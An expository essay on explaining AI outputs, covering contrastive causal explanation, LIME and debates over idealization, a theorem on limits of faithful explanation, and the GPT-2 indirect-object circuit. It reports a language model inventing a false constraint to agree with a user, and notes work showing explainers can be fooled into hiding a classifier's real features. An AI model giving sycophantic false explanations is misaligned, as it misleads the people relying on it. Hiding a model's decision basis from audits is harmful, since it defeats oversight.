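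The fourth condition causes a more serious problem for neural networks. Suppose the developer learns that there was no hidden instruction. Since she knows that the search was off, she can infer from the answer that the association exists. K then contains only one context, and nothing counts as an explanation of the answer for her. Halpern and Pearl accept this result because she already knows why the event happened. But this assumes that she has drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows. As with Gärdenfors's criterion, nothing would explain the output to a developer who had the prompt and all the weights, even if she had no idea why the model said "Sydney". To be useful for networks, K would have to represent what people have worked out so far, and a set of possible contexts is badly suited to that.

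### Choosing between explanations

The four conditions leave each listener with two explanations. To rank them, Halpern and Pearl give each context a probability. Suppose that before seeing the answer, the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the association exists and, independently, a 5% chance of a hidden instruction. The customer also thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden instruction, and a 20% chance that the search is off.

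The developer then expects "Sydney" with a probability of 1 − (0.4 × 0.95) = 62%. After she sees it, the probability of the association rises to 0.60/0.62, or about 97%, and that of the hidden instruction to 0.05/0.62, or about 8%. The customer expects "Sydney" with a probability of only 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 24%. After he sees it, the probability that the search was off rises to 83%, and that of the hidden instruction to 21%. (Each pair adds up to more than 100% because both facts could be true.) So the more probable explanation is the association for the developer and the search setting for the customer.

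Many everyday explanations fail the second condition only in unusual circumstances. In another example from Gärdenfors, Victoria has a tan, and someone explains it by saying that she took a holiday in the Canary Islands. This is not a full explanation, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have got her tan at a salon. Halpern and Pearl call it a partial explanation and measure its goodness like this:

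Goodness = Pr(X caused E | X)

These definitions use the listener's probabilities after learning E. Suppose Victoria went on a trip and came back with a tan. If the listener, given both facts, is 90% sure that it was sunny there, the explanation has a goodness of 0.9. A full explanation has a goodness of 1.

High goodness is not enough, however. The presence of oxygen could be an excellent partial explanation of a forest fire for someone who was not quite certain that there was oxygen, and yet it tells them almost nothing. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a measure of explanatory power:

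Power = Pr⁻(X causes E | X)

Here Pr⁻ is the listener's probabilities before learning E. Oxygen scores low because learning that there is oxygen in a forest barely changes how likely a fire is. Gärdenfors's own measure uses Pr⁻(E | X), which also counts cases where X and E merely occur together. The falling barometer scores highly on that measure but 0 on Halpern and Pearl's, because making it rise would not stop the rain. Gärdenfors's criterion also lets people explain an event by repeating it. "The prompt had five words and the model said 'Sydney'" guarantees that the model said "Sydney", so it would have the greatest possible explanatory power for anyone who was unsure how long the prompt was, but the third condition excludes it.

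In the app, all the explanations in the table have a power of 1, because each would guarantee "Sydney" given what the listener knows. They differ only in probability. In other cases the measures conflict. A more detailed explanation usually has more power but is less likely to be true, and Halpern and Pearl say they see no obvious way to resolve this.

Halpern and Pearl also point out that people can create an explanation by naming unknown causes. If a television has sound but no picture, and the tube may be working, the blank screen may have no explanation in a given causal model. Adding a variable for "whatever else went wrong" provides one. They compare this to explaining mysterious events by gods, or a cluster of symptoms by the name of a syndrome. "The model hallucinated" is often an explanation of this kind. It meets the formal conditions once "hallucination" is a variable, but the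 listener learns little from it beyond the fact that the answer was wrong.

### Adding the foil

None of these conditions includes a foil. Miller adds one by making the explanation a pair of values for the same variable, one that helped to cause the fact and a different one that would have helped to cause the foil. He illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies small animals from their features. Bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has four wings and a stinger, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. If the program outputs "bee" rather than "fly", the explanation consists of the differences in wings (four, not two) and stinger (present, not absent). The six legs helped to cause the answer "bee", but the explanation leaves them out because a fly also has six.

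Miller applies the same kind of conditions as Halpern and Pearl. The listener must accept that the fact occurred and the foil did not. The pair must be a contrastive cause in every context in K where its first half is true, it must contain nothing superfluous, and the listener must not already know it. In one of his examples, a planning system chooses one action over another because it has a first goal and lacks a second. Someone who knows about the first goal needs to hear only that the system lacks the second. An explanation therefore omits causes that the fact and the foil share, as well as causes that the listener already knows according to K.

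Pairs of values also help with influences that vary in size, which Lipton's condition handles poorly. In the imagined model, the association added 3 to the score of "Sydney". If it had added only 1, "Sydney" would have scored 22 and lost to "Canberra", which scored 23. The pair "3 rather than 1" therefore explains the contrast, even though the word "capital" added 2 to the score of "Canberra".

For the developer, the pair is that the association was present rather than absent, and for the customer it is that the search was off rather than on. Each pair includes a fact about what happened, as Páez requires of a contrastive explanation, and the counterfactual information that many computer scientists look for. But Miller's conditions, like Halpern and Pearl's, refer only to K, so both halves can fit the listener's beliefs even when the first half is false.

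A pair also implies that changing the value would change the output. Mahon and colleagues discuss why good explanations of language models' outputs are difficult to produce, and a separate work, *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), illustrates one difficulty with this implication. It describes an imaginary clinic that first uses a simple risk score, in which a raised level of troponin, a blood marker, always adds exactly 1 point. The clinic later adds a chatbot. When a user named Dana asks what would change its recommendation to fast-track a patient, the chatbot mentions a normal troponin level and a less worrying heart trace. When she asks about changing the troponin alone, it replies that this depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards fast-tracking. Both replies are sensible, but she can't rely on them to predict what a particular change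 will do.

### Listeners with false beliefs

If explanations are relative to what people believe, someone with false beliefs may find a false explanation best. Suppose the customer distrusts the company and had given the hidden instruction a 50% chance instead of 5%. He would then have given "Sydney" a 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 60% chance. After seeing it, he would give the hidden instruction an 83% chance and "the search was off" only 33%. Both explanations have a goodness and a power of 1, so the false one, the hidden instruction, is at least as good for him on all of Halpern and Pearl's measures and much better on probability.

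Mistaken beliefs about AI systems are probably common. Yang, Folke and Shafto argue in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people project their own beliefs onto an AI and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. A customer who would look up a capital city before answering may well assume that the app did the same.

An explainer who goes along with such assumptions can end up inventing reasons. In an example from *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), a user asks why a course plan does not put Programming Fundamentals in semester 3. The question implied that something ruled out semester 3, but a plan with the course in that semester would have been equally good, and the paper's constraint-based method correctly found no conflict. When a language model was simply asked to explain, however, it claimed that semester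 3 would violate the prerequisite timing for other subjects. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to avoid contradicting the user.

Some evidence also suggests that making explanations look better to people can make them less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could edit an input to change their own decision. Prompting that guided the models with rationales produced smaller edits that agreed better with the evidence people would cite. But these edits were less faithful, which in that study means that they changed the models' decisions less reliably. Larger models did better on both counts, so agreement with people and faithfulness do not always conflict, but neither can be used to measure the other.

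### What it costs to require truth

Halpern and Pearl describe the obvious remedy of adding the actual context to the definition and requiring X to be true in it. They say this would not significantly affect their discussion. The remedy works well for the distrustful customer. The hidden instruction no longer counts as an explanation, and "the search was off" still does, even though he considered it less likely.

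It works for him only because he had not ruled out the truth. Another customer might be certain that the search was on, but unsure whether a hidden instruction or a misleading web page led to the answer. The original definition would accept both as explanations for him, and requiring truth excludes them because they are false. The true explanation, that the search was off, does not qualify either, because the fourth condition requires him to consider it possible. He is left with no explanation, although a simple one exists and he needs it more than the other listeners do.

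Halpern and Pearl mention that one could also require K to include the actual context, so that K represents knowledge and not just belief. That would avoid the awkward result, but only by excluding this customer from the definition. A better solution is to let an explanation correct the listener's beliefs. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) uses a framework from earlier work that allows this. In that framework, an ordinary explanation adds information to the listener's beliefs until what they observed follows, while a "counterfactual explanation" overwrites the listener's false beliefs. The explainer can then tell the customer that the search was off, which replaces his belief that it was on.

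The drawback is that K alone no longer determines what counts as an explanation. The explainer has to find out what caused the output before considering what the listener believes. This seems acceptable because the listener's beliefs cannot establish that an explanation is true, although they are a good guide to which of several true explanations to give.

Requiring X to be true is not enough, because the causal model may still be wrong. As with van Fraassen's "because", a true statement about an active part of the network could meet all four conditions even if that part had no effect on the answer. So the truth requirement has to cover the causal link as well as the fact. For the app, an engineer can check the link by switching the search on and asking again. For a part inside a network, she has to intervene on that part.

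*Self-CTRL* (2026) adopts the view that an explanation is useful if it helps someone predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Its example is a model whose stated policy is to refuse a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the statement is accurate, an auditor can use it to predict when the model will refuse too much or too little. This standard depends on what the explanation does for a listener, but anyone can check the resulting predictions against the model's behaviour.

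A false explanation can pass such a test if the inputs are too similar. If the developer only rewords the question and leaves the search off, someone who believes in the hidden instruction will correctly predict "Sydney" every time. If the developer turns the search on, that person will still predict "Sydney", but the app will answer "Canberra".

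## A simple stand-in model for an opaque classifier

One way to explain an AI system's decision is to build a much simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs on similar inputs, and to base the explanation on how the simple model works. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed a method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It explains single decisions by classifiers, which are systems that sort inputs into categories. The simple model works quite differently from the classifier, and its users know this. Philosophers have therefore used LIME to debate whether a falsehood can explain an output, or at least help people understand it.

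### How LIME fits its stand-in

LIME treats the classifier as a function f, which takes an input and returns the probability of a category. To explain the output for one input, x, the software makes many variants of x, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the classifier on each variant, gives more weight to the variants closest to x, and fits a simple model g to the results. The rule for choosing g is

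ξ(x) = argmin (g ∈ G) [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

G is the set of simple models on offer, such as weighted sums or small decision trees. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. LIME picks the g for which the two add up to the least. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums of features and this measure of mismatch:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

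Here z is a variant, and z′ is the same variant written as a list of which words or patches are present. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as the distance D from x grows, and σ determines how fast. The penalty Ω is infinite if g uses more than K features, which keeps the explanation short.

Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) also describes the method for loan applications, where the software varies numbers such as the salary. For example, an invented bank's classifier approves a loan if its score, the probability of approval, is at least 0.5. For an income of s thousand dollars, where s is at most 100, the score is (s/100)². If the applicant earns more than $90,000 and owes more than $20,000, the classifier subtracts 0.3. An applicant who earns $60,000 and owes $10,000 scores 0.36, so the bank rejects her.

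Suppose LIME tries five incomes, each with a debt of $10,000 and of $30,000. To keep the sums simple, only income counts towards the distance, and σ is $10,000. The best fit is the straight line

g = 0.364 + 0.012 × (s − 60)

with a weight of practically zero for debt. The table compares the line with the classifier for a debt of $10,000.

| Income | Weight in the fit | Classifier | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
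| $20,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| $50,000 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| $60,000 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| $70,000 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| $100,000 | 0.0000001 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The classifier follows a curve, but between $50,000 and $70,000 the line is off by less than 0.01. At both ends of the table it is off by about 0.16, and for the lowest income it gives a negative probability. The line puts the income the applicant would have needed to get the loan at about $71,300, while the true figure is about $70,700.

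The method has helped people find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one decision gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. Although LIME's explanation falsely treats the classifier as a weighted sum, it revealed a fault that the accuracy figure had hidden.

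LIME's explanations are contrastive only in some cases. The software fits a separate stand-in for each category. With two categories, whatever favours approval counts against rejection, so the weights explain why the bank rejected the applicant rather than approving her. With more categories, a picture's furry patches may favour "Labrador" and "poodle" equally, so explaining why the classifier chose one over the other requires the difference between the two sets of weights.

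### The charge that such explanations must be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote in 2019 that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". She argued, in a passage Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*, that an explanation completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal that model, so nobody would need the original. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should use models simple enough to understand directly.

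Rudin's argument refutes the claim that the stand-in and the classifier compute the same function. That claim is plainly false for the invented bank, but the applicant can learn something from LIME without believing it. The statement "At around your income, each extra $1,000 would have added about 1.2 percentage points" is true of the bank's classifier, though it leaves out most of what the classifier does. Her argument therefore shows that a short stand-in is incomplete, but an incomplete statement can still be true. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and they asked only for a good match near the input.

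Fleisher quotes a related objection about truth from Boris Babic and colleagues, who say that the reasons such methods produce are not necessarily the classifier's actual reasons, or even causally related to them. LIME partly avoids this problem because it changes the inputs and records what the classifier does. In the example of the invented bank, the weight on income reflects a real effect of income on the score.

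But the protection fails if the classifier treats the variants differently from real inputs. Suppose the bank's classifier recognizes artificial applications and scores them by income, but scores real ones by postcode. Suppose also that the applicant's postcode happens to give her the same score, 0.36. LIME would fit the same line as before, and "your income was too low" would be false. Something like this is possible in practice. Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that Dylan Slack and colleagues hid the feature that mattered most to a classifier from both LIME and SHAP, a related method. Such results undermine these methods more than Rudin's general argument does, because they show that particular explanations were false about the decisions they were meant to explain.

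### Aiming at understanding instead

Páez accepts that an explanation has to be true and concludes that people should seek understanding of opaque models instead of explanations. He thinks understanding is compatible with some falsehood. He cites philosophers who require only the central propositions behind someone's understanding to be true, and others, such as Catherine Elgin, who drop even that requirement.

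Elgin's standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). The law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, yet learning the law helps students understand gases. Elgin calls these assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". Similarly, Páez asks only that a stand-in model be "true enough" of its target, and judges people's understanding by how successfully they use the system.

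His case depends on the claim that true explanations of opaque models are unattainable. He gives several reasons. Training involves randomness, and nobody can trace a network's failures to particular causal paths in its inner layers. The effect of changing one input depends on all the others, so knowing the weights does not tell us how the inputs relate to the output. And many different sets of weights would perform equally well, so nobody can verify which produced a given output.

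The last reason seems mistaken. The data may not determine the weights, but the developers can read them from a file, so only outsiders have to guess. Randomness during training does not matter either, because the weights stay fixed once training is over. Relating weights to inputs is difficult, which makes a true explanation hard to find and understand, but still possible.

Using a system successfully is also weak evidence that someone understands its decisions. A person with a false belief about the system can still predict every familiar case correctly, as with the hidden instruction in the app.

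### Idealization or deception

Fleisher defends LIME and keeps the word "explanation". He grants that a stand-in computes a different function from the original model and sometimes gives a different output, but he argues that it can still give people significant understanding. If those flaws ruled out understanding, the ideal gas law would give none either, since it also misdescribes how gases work and fails outside certain conditions. Scientists still use that law, even though the van der Waals equation accounts for interactions between molecules and is more accurate.

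He names three benefits of idealizations, all of which the invented loan illustrates:

- Simplification: a person can work out the line's prediction with pen and paper.
- Flagging: the ideal gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero, which tells a competent user that they make no important difference. LIME does the same by giving debt a weight of zero.
- Focus: debt does matter to the classifier above $90,000, but the applicant is more interested in small changes to her own application than in what happens to the rich.

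A model can have the third benefit even if it contains quite drastic falsehoods. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions remove complications that affect real bats and make the long-run benefit of mutual help easier to see.

Fleisher tolerates falsehood in the shape of LIME's stand-in model, but he still requires the claim about what made the difference to be true. For him, an explanation consists of information about causal patterns. If a bank justifies a rejection by the applicant's low income, he says, it had better be true that her income drove the decision.

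A stand-in can have all three of the benefits Fleisher names and still be wrong. LIME gives the same line for the honest bank and for the one that secretly uses postcodes, so both stand-ins are equally simple, flag debt equally clearly and have the same focus. Fleisher treats the benefits only as fallible evidence and adds that a stand-in must also predict well. He concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most, and that successful uses may still be rare. He concludes only that no objection in principle rules out such methods.

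Sullivan thinks this leaves the important question open, because a method can aim at idealization and fail. She compares the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The assumption was abandoned because it overstated farms' share of the pollution. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, but the gas law distorts only factors that make no difference to the result.

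Her SIDEs framework (the name stands for separating idealizations from deceptive explanations) has four stages:

1. Purpose. What is the explanation for, and is that appropriate here? An engineer may want to find faults, while an applicant wants to know how to get a loan.
2. Idealization practice. How do the researchers simplify, and what justifies doing it that way for this purpose?
3. Ideals and rules. What values govern the practice, and which test shows that the stand-in meets them?
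4. Explanations for users. Do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits?

A stand-in must pass each stage, and the stages must fit together. For LIME, Sullivan assumes a practice Michael Strevens described, in which scientists distort only factors that make no difference. She then considers three rules for the third stage.

The first, "map", requires the stand-in to give the same output as the original model for every input. The invented line fails because the classifier approves an applicant earning $71,000 and the stand-in does not. The second, "elimination", requires that the decision stay the same when the features the stand-in treats as irrelevant are removed. The line passes for the rejected applicant, whose debt does not affect her score. The third, "prob", requires only that one of the other rules hold with a high enough probability. Sullivan considers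 this suitable for finding faults, but not for people who want the actual reason for a decision.

Neither of the first two rules is enough on its own. Two models can agree on every input but reach their outputs in different ways, so a stand-in can pass "map" without revealing the reasons for a decision. A stand-in that lists every feature as relevant passes "elimination" trivially, which is why Strevens's test also involves finding the smallest set that still produces the result. The bank with the secret postcode rule might pass "elimination" too. An application without a postcode is artificial, so the classifier would go back to scoring by income and reject it again. A comparison on real applications would be more likely to expose the bank. Sullivan suggests that a method may need to satisfy both rules.

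She judges LIME and SHAP unfavourably. In one comparison of such methods, the best reached nearly 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. She knows of no experiment that tests "elimination", and Slack's results suggest that the methods would not pass it reliably. They may also fail at the first stage, because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to establish users' trust, and Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found that LIME could be used to manipulate it. The low agreement between models shows mainly that the stand-ins are incomplete. Failing "elimination" would be more serious, because it would mean that the stand-in had wrongly marked a feature as irrelevant to a decision.

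### Keeping truth and the ideal gas law

Some philosophers think idealizations are compatible with Hempel's requirement that an explanation be true. Potochnik sets out their views in *Abandoning Veritism* before arguing against them. Christopher Pincock holds that a genuine explanation consists only of true propositions. On his view, scientists use false propositions, for example to interpret a model, but these are not part of the explanation. Suppose we halve a gas's volume and its pressure roughly doubles. The explanation includes the true proposition that the same molecules now hit the walls about twice as often, but not the false one that the molecules do not interact.

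Strevens also keeps the explanation true, but he thinks the physicist uses the false assumption of zero forces between molecules to show that those forces make no difference. Sullivan points out that a more accurate equation supports this, because however many terms physicists add for the interactions, those terms contribute almost nothing at low pressure and high temperature.

Kareem Khalifa defends a weaker standard, "quasi-factivism", under which understanding requires belief in an approximately true explanation. Idealizations only help people reach that understanding. The ideal gas law meets this standard where its predictions are nearly right, but fails at high pressure, where interactions between molecules matter.

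Potochnik replies that false assumptions help an explanation because they are false. Her main evidence is that scientists go on using idealized explanations when more accurate ones are available. If truth were the aim, she argues, they should replace the ideal gas law wherever they can. Scientists also keep several accounts of the same phenomenon, each with its own idealizations, because people want to know different things about it. In her view, the assumption that molecules do not interact is part of the explanation, because it shows that the gas fits a simple pattern despite its complications.

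Pincock and Potochnik disagree mostly about whether a false assumption is part of an explanation or a tool for finding it. Pincock can say that scientists keep the gas law because it helps them see a true and simple pattern, and his view does not require an explanation to include every truth. Potochnik insists that explanations need some standard of accuracy, and says that an idealized model should be approximately true even if its assumptions are not.

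This makes little practical difference to the rejected applicant. Pincock would leave "the classifier is linear" out of the explanation and include what the line shows about the effect of income. Khalifa would accept the line itself as approximately true for incomes near the applicant's. Potochnik would count the false assumption of linearity as part of what helps the applicant understand. None of them would have reason to accept "your income was too low" if the bank had rejected her because of her postcode. So LIME gives little support to the idea that a false account of the cause can explain an output.

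An advantage of Pincock's version is that writers of such explanations must state only truths, so they have to include the range of incomes for which a statement holds. "Each extra $1,000 adds 1.2 percentage points" is false as a general statement about the bank's classifier. It becomes true, to a good approximation, only with the words "for incomes between about $50,000 and $70,000".

### Matching every observation

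In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) replace truth with empirical adequacy, a standard from van Fraassen's philosophy of science. They take this to mean that a stand-in agrees with the original model on all available observations. They want the makers of an AI system to maintain such a stand-in for as long as the system is in use, and to use it to answer people's questions. If a new observation contradicts the stand-in, the makers must revise it. They must also document their assumptions and changes so that outsiders can check them. The proposal includes an algorithm that builds and updates a set of rules in this way, which the researchers tried on a neural network that classifies data in tables.

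This standard is stricter than LIME's, which allows errors even on the variants LIME has tried. But a stand-in can meet it and still be false. Suppose nobody with a high income and a large debt has ever applied to the invented bank. A stand-in using only (s/100)², without the rule about debt, matches every observation. It is false from the start, but it counts as adequate until the first such applicant arrives. Müller and colleagues accept this and make no claim about the original model's hidden reasoning.

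Their standard is also weaker than van Fraassen's, which covers everything observable, including what nobody has yet observed. He relaxes the truth requirement only for theories, not for direct answers, so a bank that followed him could use a merely adequate stand-in to look for answers but would have to check that the answer it gave the applicant was true.

Van Fraassen's caution about what lies behind the observations is also less necessary for a neural network than for physics, because developers can record what happens inside the network. Müller and colleagues allow measurements from inside the original model to count as observations. Attribution graphs, which trace computations inside language models, use stand-ins that imitate internal parts of those models. A stand-in that has to match more of the original's internal workings has fewer ways to be adequate but false.

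### Truth about the model and truth about the world

Scientists often use these methods to learn about the world through a model, which can introduce a different kind of falsehood. Suppose a model accurately predicts which patients will develop a disease, and an explanation correctly states that the model relies on the level of a protein. The protein may cause the disease, or the disease may raise the protein's level long before symptoms appear.

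Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations cannot close this gap. Scientists test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes, so even perfect scores on both would not answer that question.

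Oh and Jin reject what they call the strong reading, that a faithful explanation of a reliable model shows how the phenomenon actually works. They accept the weak reading, that it shows only how the phenomenon might work and gives scientists a hypothesis to investigate. They add the condition that something else, such as established theory or an experiment, must support the hypothesis before it deserves to be taken seriously.

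The argument concerns truth about the disease, so it does not count against "the model relied on the protein" as an explanation of the model's output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), an earlier defence of such methods, separates the two questions in a similar way. Oh argues that approximate explanations can advance scientific understanding if scientists acknowledge their limits and test them. He suggests that this may require less strict truth than interpretability does, since interpretability aims at factual explanations of how a model behaves. People who ask why a model gave an output want that kind of explanation, so his stricter standard applies.

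### What a complete explanation would cost

A mathematical result from 2026 seems to support Rudin. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold together: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. Their inequality, slightly simplified in notation, is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[b|e| + 2 log(b|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

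X is an input, Y is the correct output, and E is the average over the task. Q(Y|X) is the probability that the AI gives the correct output, so the first term is small if the AI performs well. |e| is the length of the explanation e in characters, and b is the maximum number of bits per character. C(Y|X), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. The constant c does not depend on the AI or the task.

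The idea behind the inequality comes from data compression. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer calculate the probability of every output, and with those probabilities it can store the correct output in about −log Q bits. The explanation and the stored bits together form a program that produces the output, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program. Suppose the shortest program has a million bits and the AI's probabilities allow the output to be stored in 200,000. The explanation must then supply about 800,000 bits, or roughly 114,000 characters at 7 bits each, for a single input.

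The result rests on several assumptions:

- "Completely faithful" means that a fixed program can calculate the AI's output probabilities from the explanation to any desired precision.
- A long explanation is not interpretable. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for interpretability but not as sufficient.
- The task is complex in the sense that C(Y|X) is large on average. They admit that nobody can calculate this in practice for the tasks that matter, and they expect evidence for it to come from experience with AI.
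- Computing time doesn't matter, so an explanation counts as completely faithful even if using it would take centuries.

The inequality also matters little for the kind of decision that LIME usually explains. A very short program can print "approved" or "rejected", so C(Y|X) is tiny when the output is a single yes or no. The result is about systems with long and complicated outputs, such as chatbots and image generators. Even for those, part of the complexity may be randomness, which also makes the first term of the inequality large and leaves less for the explanation to supply. Suzuki and Wang reply that the two do not cancel out in general.

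Where the theorem applies, it shows only that short explanations of complex systems will remain incomplete. It doesn't rule out a short, true statement about part of what an AI does, and Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining the parts that matter for the application. They go too far when they advise governments to assume that explanations will remain "unfaithful". A regulator can accept that a bank's explanation leaves things out and still require everything in it to be true.

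## Why GPT-2 picks one name rather than another: a circuit measured by contrast

LIME changes a model's inputs and records its outputs. Mechanistic researchers also change the model's internal computation, which lets them test claims about its parts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this method to study how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by today's standards, chooses the next word in unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

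A person could find the answer by listing the names (Mary, John, John), dropping any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that a small part of GPT-2 does roughly this.

### The score compares two names

Wang and colleagues judged the model mainly by its logit difference, which for this sentence is

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, each made by putting random names, places and objects into one of 15 templates. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences.

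But the right name had an average probability of only 49%. If "John" was about 35 times less probable, it had one or two percent, so nearly half of the probability was on words other than the two names. The logit difference does not include those words. A part of the network that raised the logits of both names equally, as the word "Australia" did for "Sydney" and "Canberra", could make "Mary" the most likely word without changing the logit difference.

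In one of the study's comparisons, the researchers added a sentence that mentioned John once more. The average probability of "Mary" rose from 49% to 59%, but the logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64. The probability of "John" was already very low, so most of the ten-point increase must have come from other words. Something about the longer text made "Mary" more likely without much affecting the choice between the names.

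The fact to be explained is therefore a contrast. An account of the logit difference can explain why GPT-2 favoured "Mary" over "John", but not why it predicted a name at all.

### Swapping the output of one part

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block called an MLP. An attention head carries information from earlier words to later ones. At each word, it spreads its attention over that word and those before it, and adds information from them to the numbers that represent the current word. The MLP processes each word's numbers separately.

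To find out which heads matter, researchers use activation patching. An activation is the output of some part of the network on a particular input, and patching means replacing it with that part's output on a different input. In outline, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on an altered sentence, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", and store the output of every head.
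3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the output of one head with its stored output from the altered sentence.
4. Let the rest of the network carry on from there, and measure the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" again.

If patching a head lowers the difference from 3.5 to 2, for example, that head was carrying information that favoured "Mary" over "John". The altered sentence has the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and no single answer makes sense. Patching thus removes the information needed to choose between the names and keeps most of the rest.

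Step 4 does not show how the head had its effect, because a head can raise the score of "Mary" directly or influence other heads that do. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, a more selective version in which the replaced output reaches only chosen destinations. They first tested the direct routes from each head to the final scores and found a few heads that mattered. Then they looked for the heads that influenced those, working back towards the beginning of the sentence.

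The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At "went", they record that the word before was "John". |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", they attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat. |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", they attend to "went", using the record made there, and send the same kind of signal. |
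| S-inhibition heads (4) | At the final "to", they pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John". (S stands for subject.) |
| Name mover heads (3) | At the final "to", they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to. |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | They lower the score of the name they attend to. |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | They take over the copying if the name movers are knocked out. |

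The researchers also tested whether each class of heads does what its label suggests. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. When they simulated what these heads would write if they attended to a single name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also found that the duplicate token and induction heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and hardly anything about which name it was. This can't be inferred from the three-step recipe. When they changed these heads' output to indicate a different position for the first "John", the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, it fell by less than 8% as much.

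### What the rest of the network still supplies

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues knocked out every attention head outside it and measured the logit difference again. It fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's performance. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each belongs to the circuit only at certain words, and these pairs of head and word make up 1.1% of all such pairs.

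To knock out a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. They took a separate average for each template, so that every position kept its grammatical role. They avoided setting the output to zero because later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual level of activity, and zeros gave erratic results.

Averaging removes whatever varies between these sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps whatever stays the same. If a head outside the circuit always signals that a name comes next, its average still does. The 87% therefore shows that the circuit can choose between the names when the rest of the network supplies the information these sentences share, but not that its 26 heads could complete the sentence by themselves.

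Replacing outputs with averages also assumes that an average works as a typical, neutral input to later layers, although an average of many activations may be unlike any single one. The result also depends on which sentences are averaged. In the original type of sentence, one name always occurs twice, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. The researchers removed that information by averaging over sentences with three different names. Their explanation therefore has, in effect, a second foil, because the full question is why GPT-2 favours "Mary" over "John" after this sentence rather than after one with three different names.

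The MLPs kept running throughout. The model could still do the task when the researchers knocked out any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. So the circuit leaves out parts that, together, the model needs to do the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the MLPs to future work.

### Is it true that these heads make the difference?

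The central claim is that the heads in the circuit cause most of the difference between the two names' scores in sentences of this kind. This is stronger than the claim that a stand-in model like LIME's matches the outputs, and patching tests it directly. If a head had merely been active whenever the right name was coming, as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it, patching that head would have left the logit difference unchanged.

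When the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. That result alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter. But they are still a cause, like the first match in Halpern and Pearl's story of the two arsonists, except that the backup heads, unlike the second arsonist, act only if the name movers fail. Measuring what the name movers contribute therefore requires keeping the backups from responding. Path patching does this by sending the name movers' changed output to the final scores without passing it through other heads.

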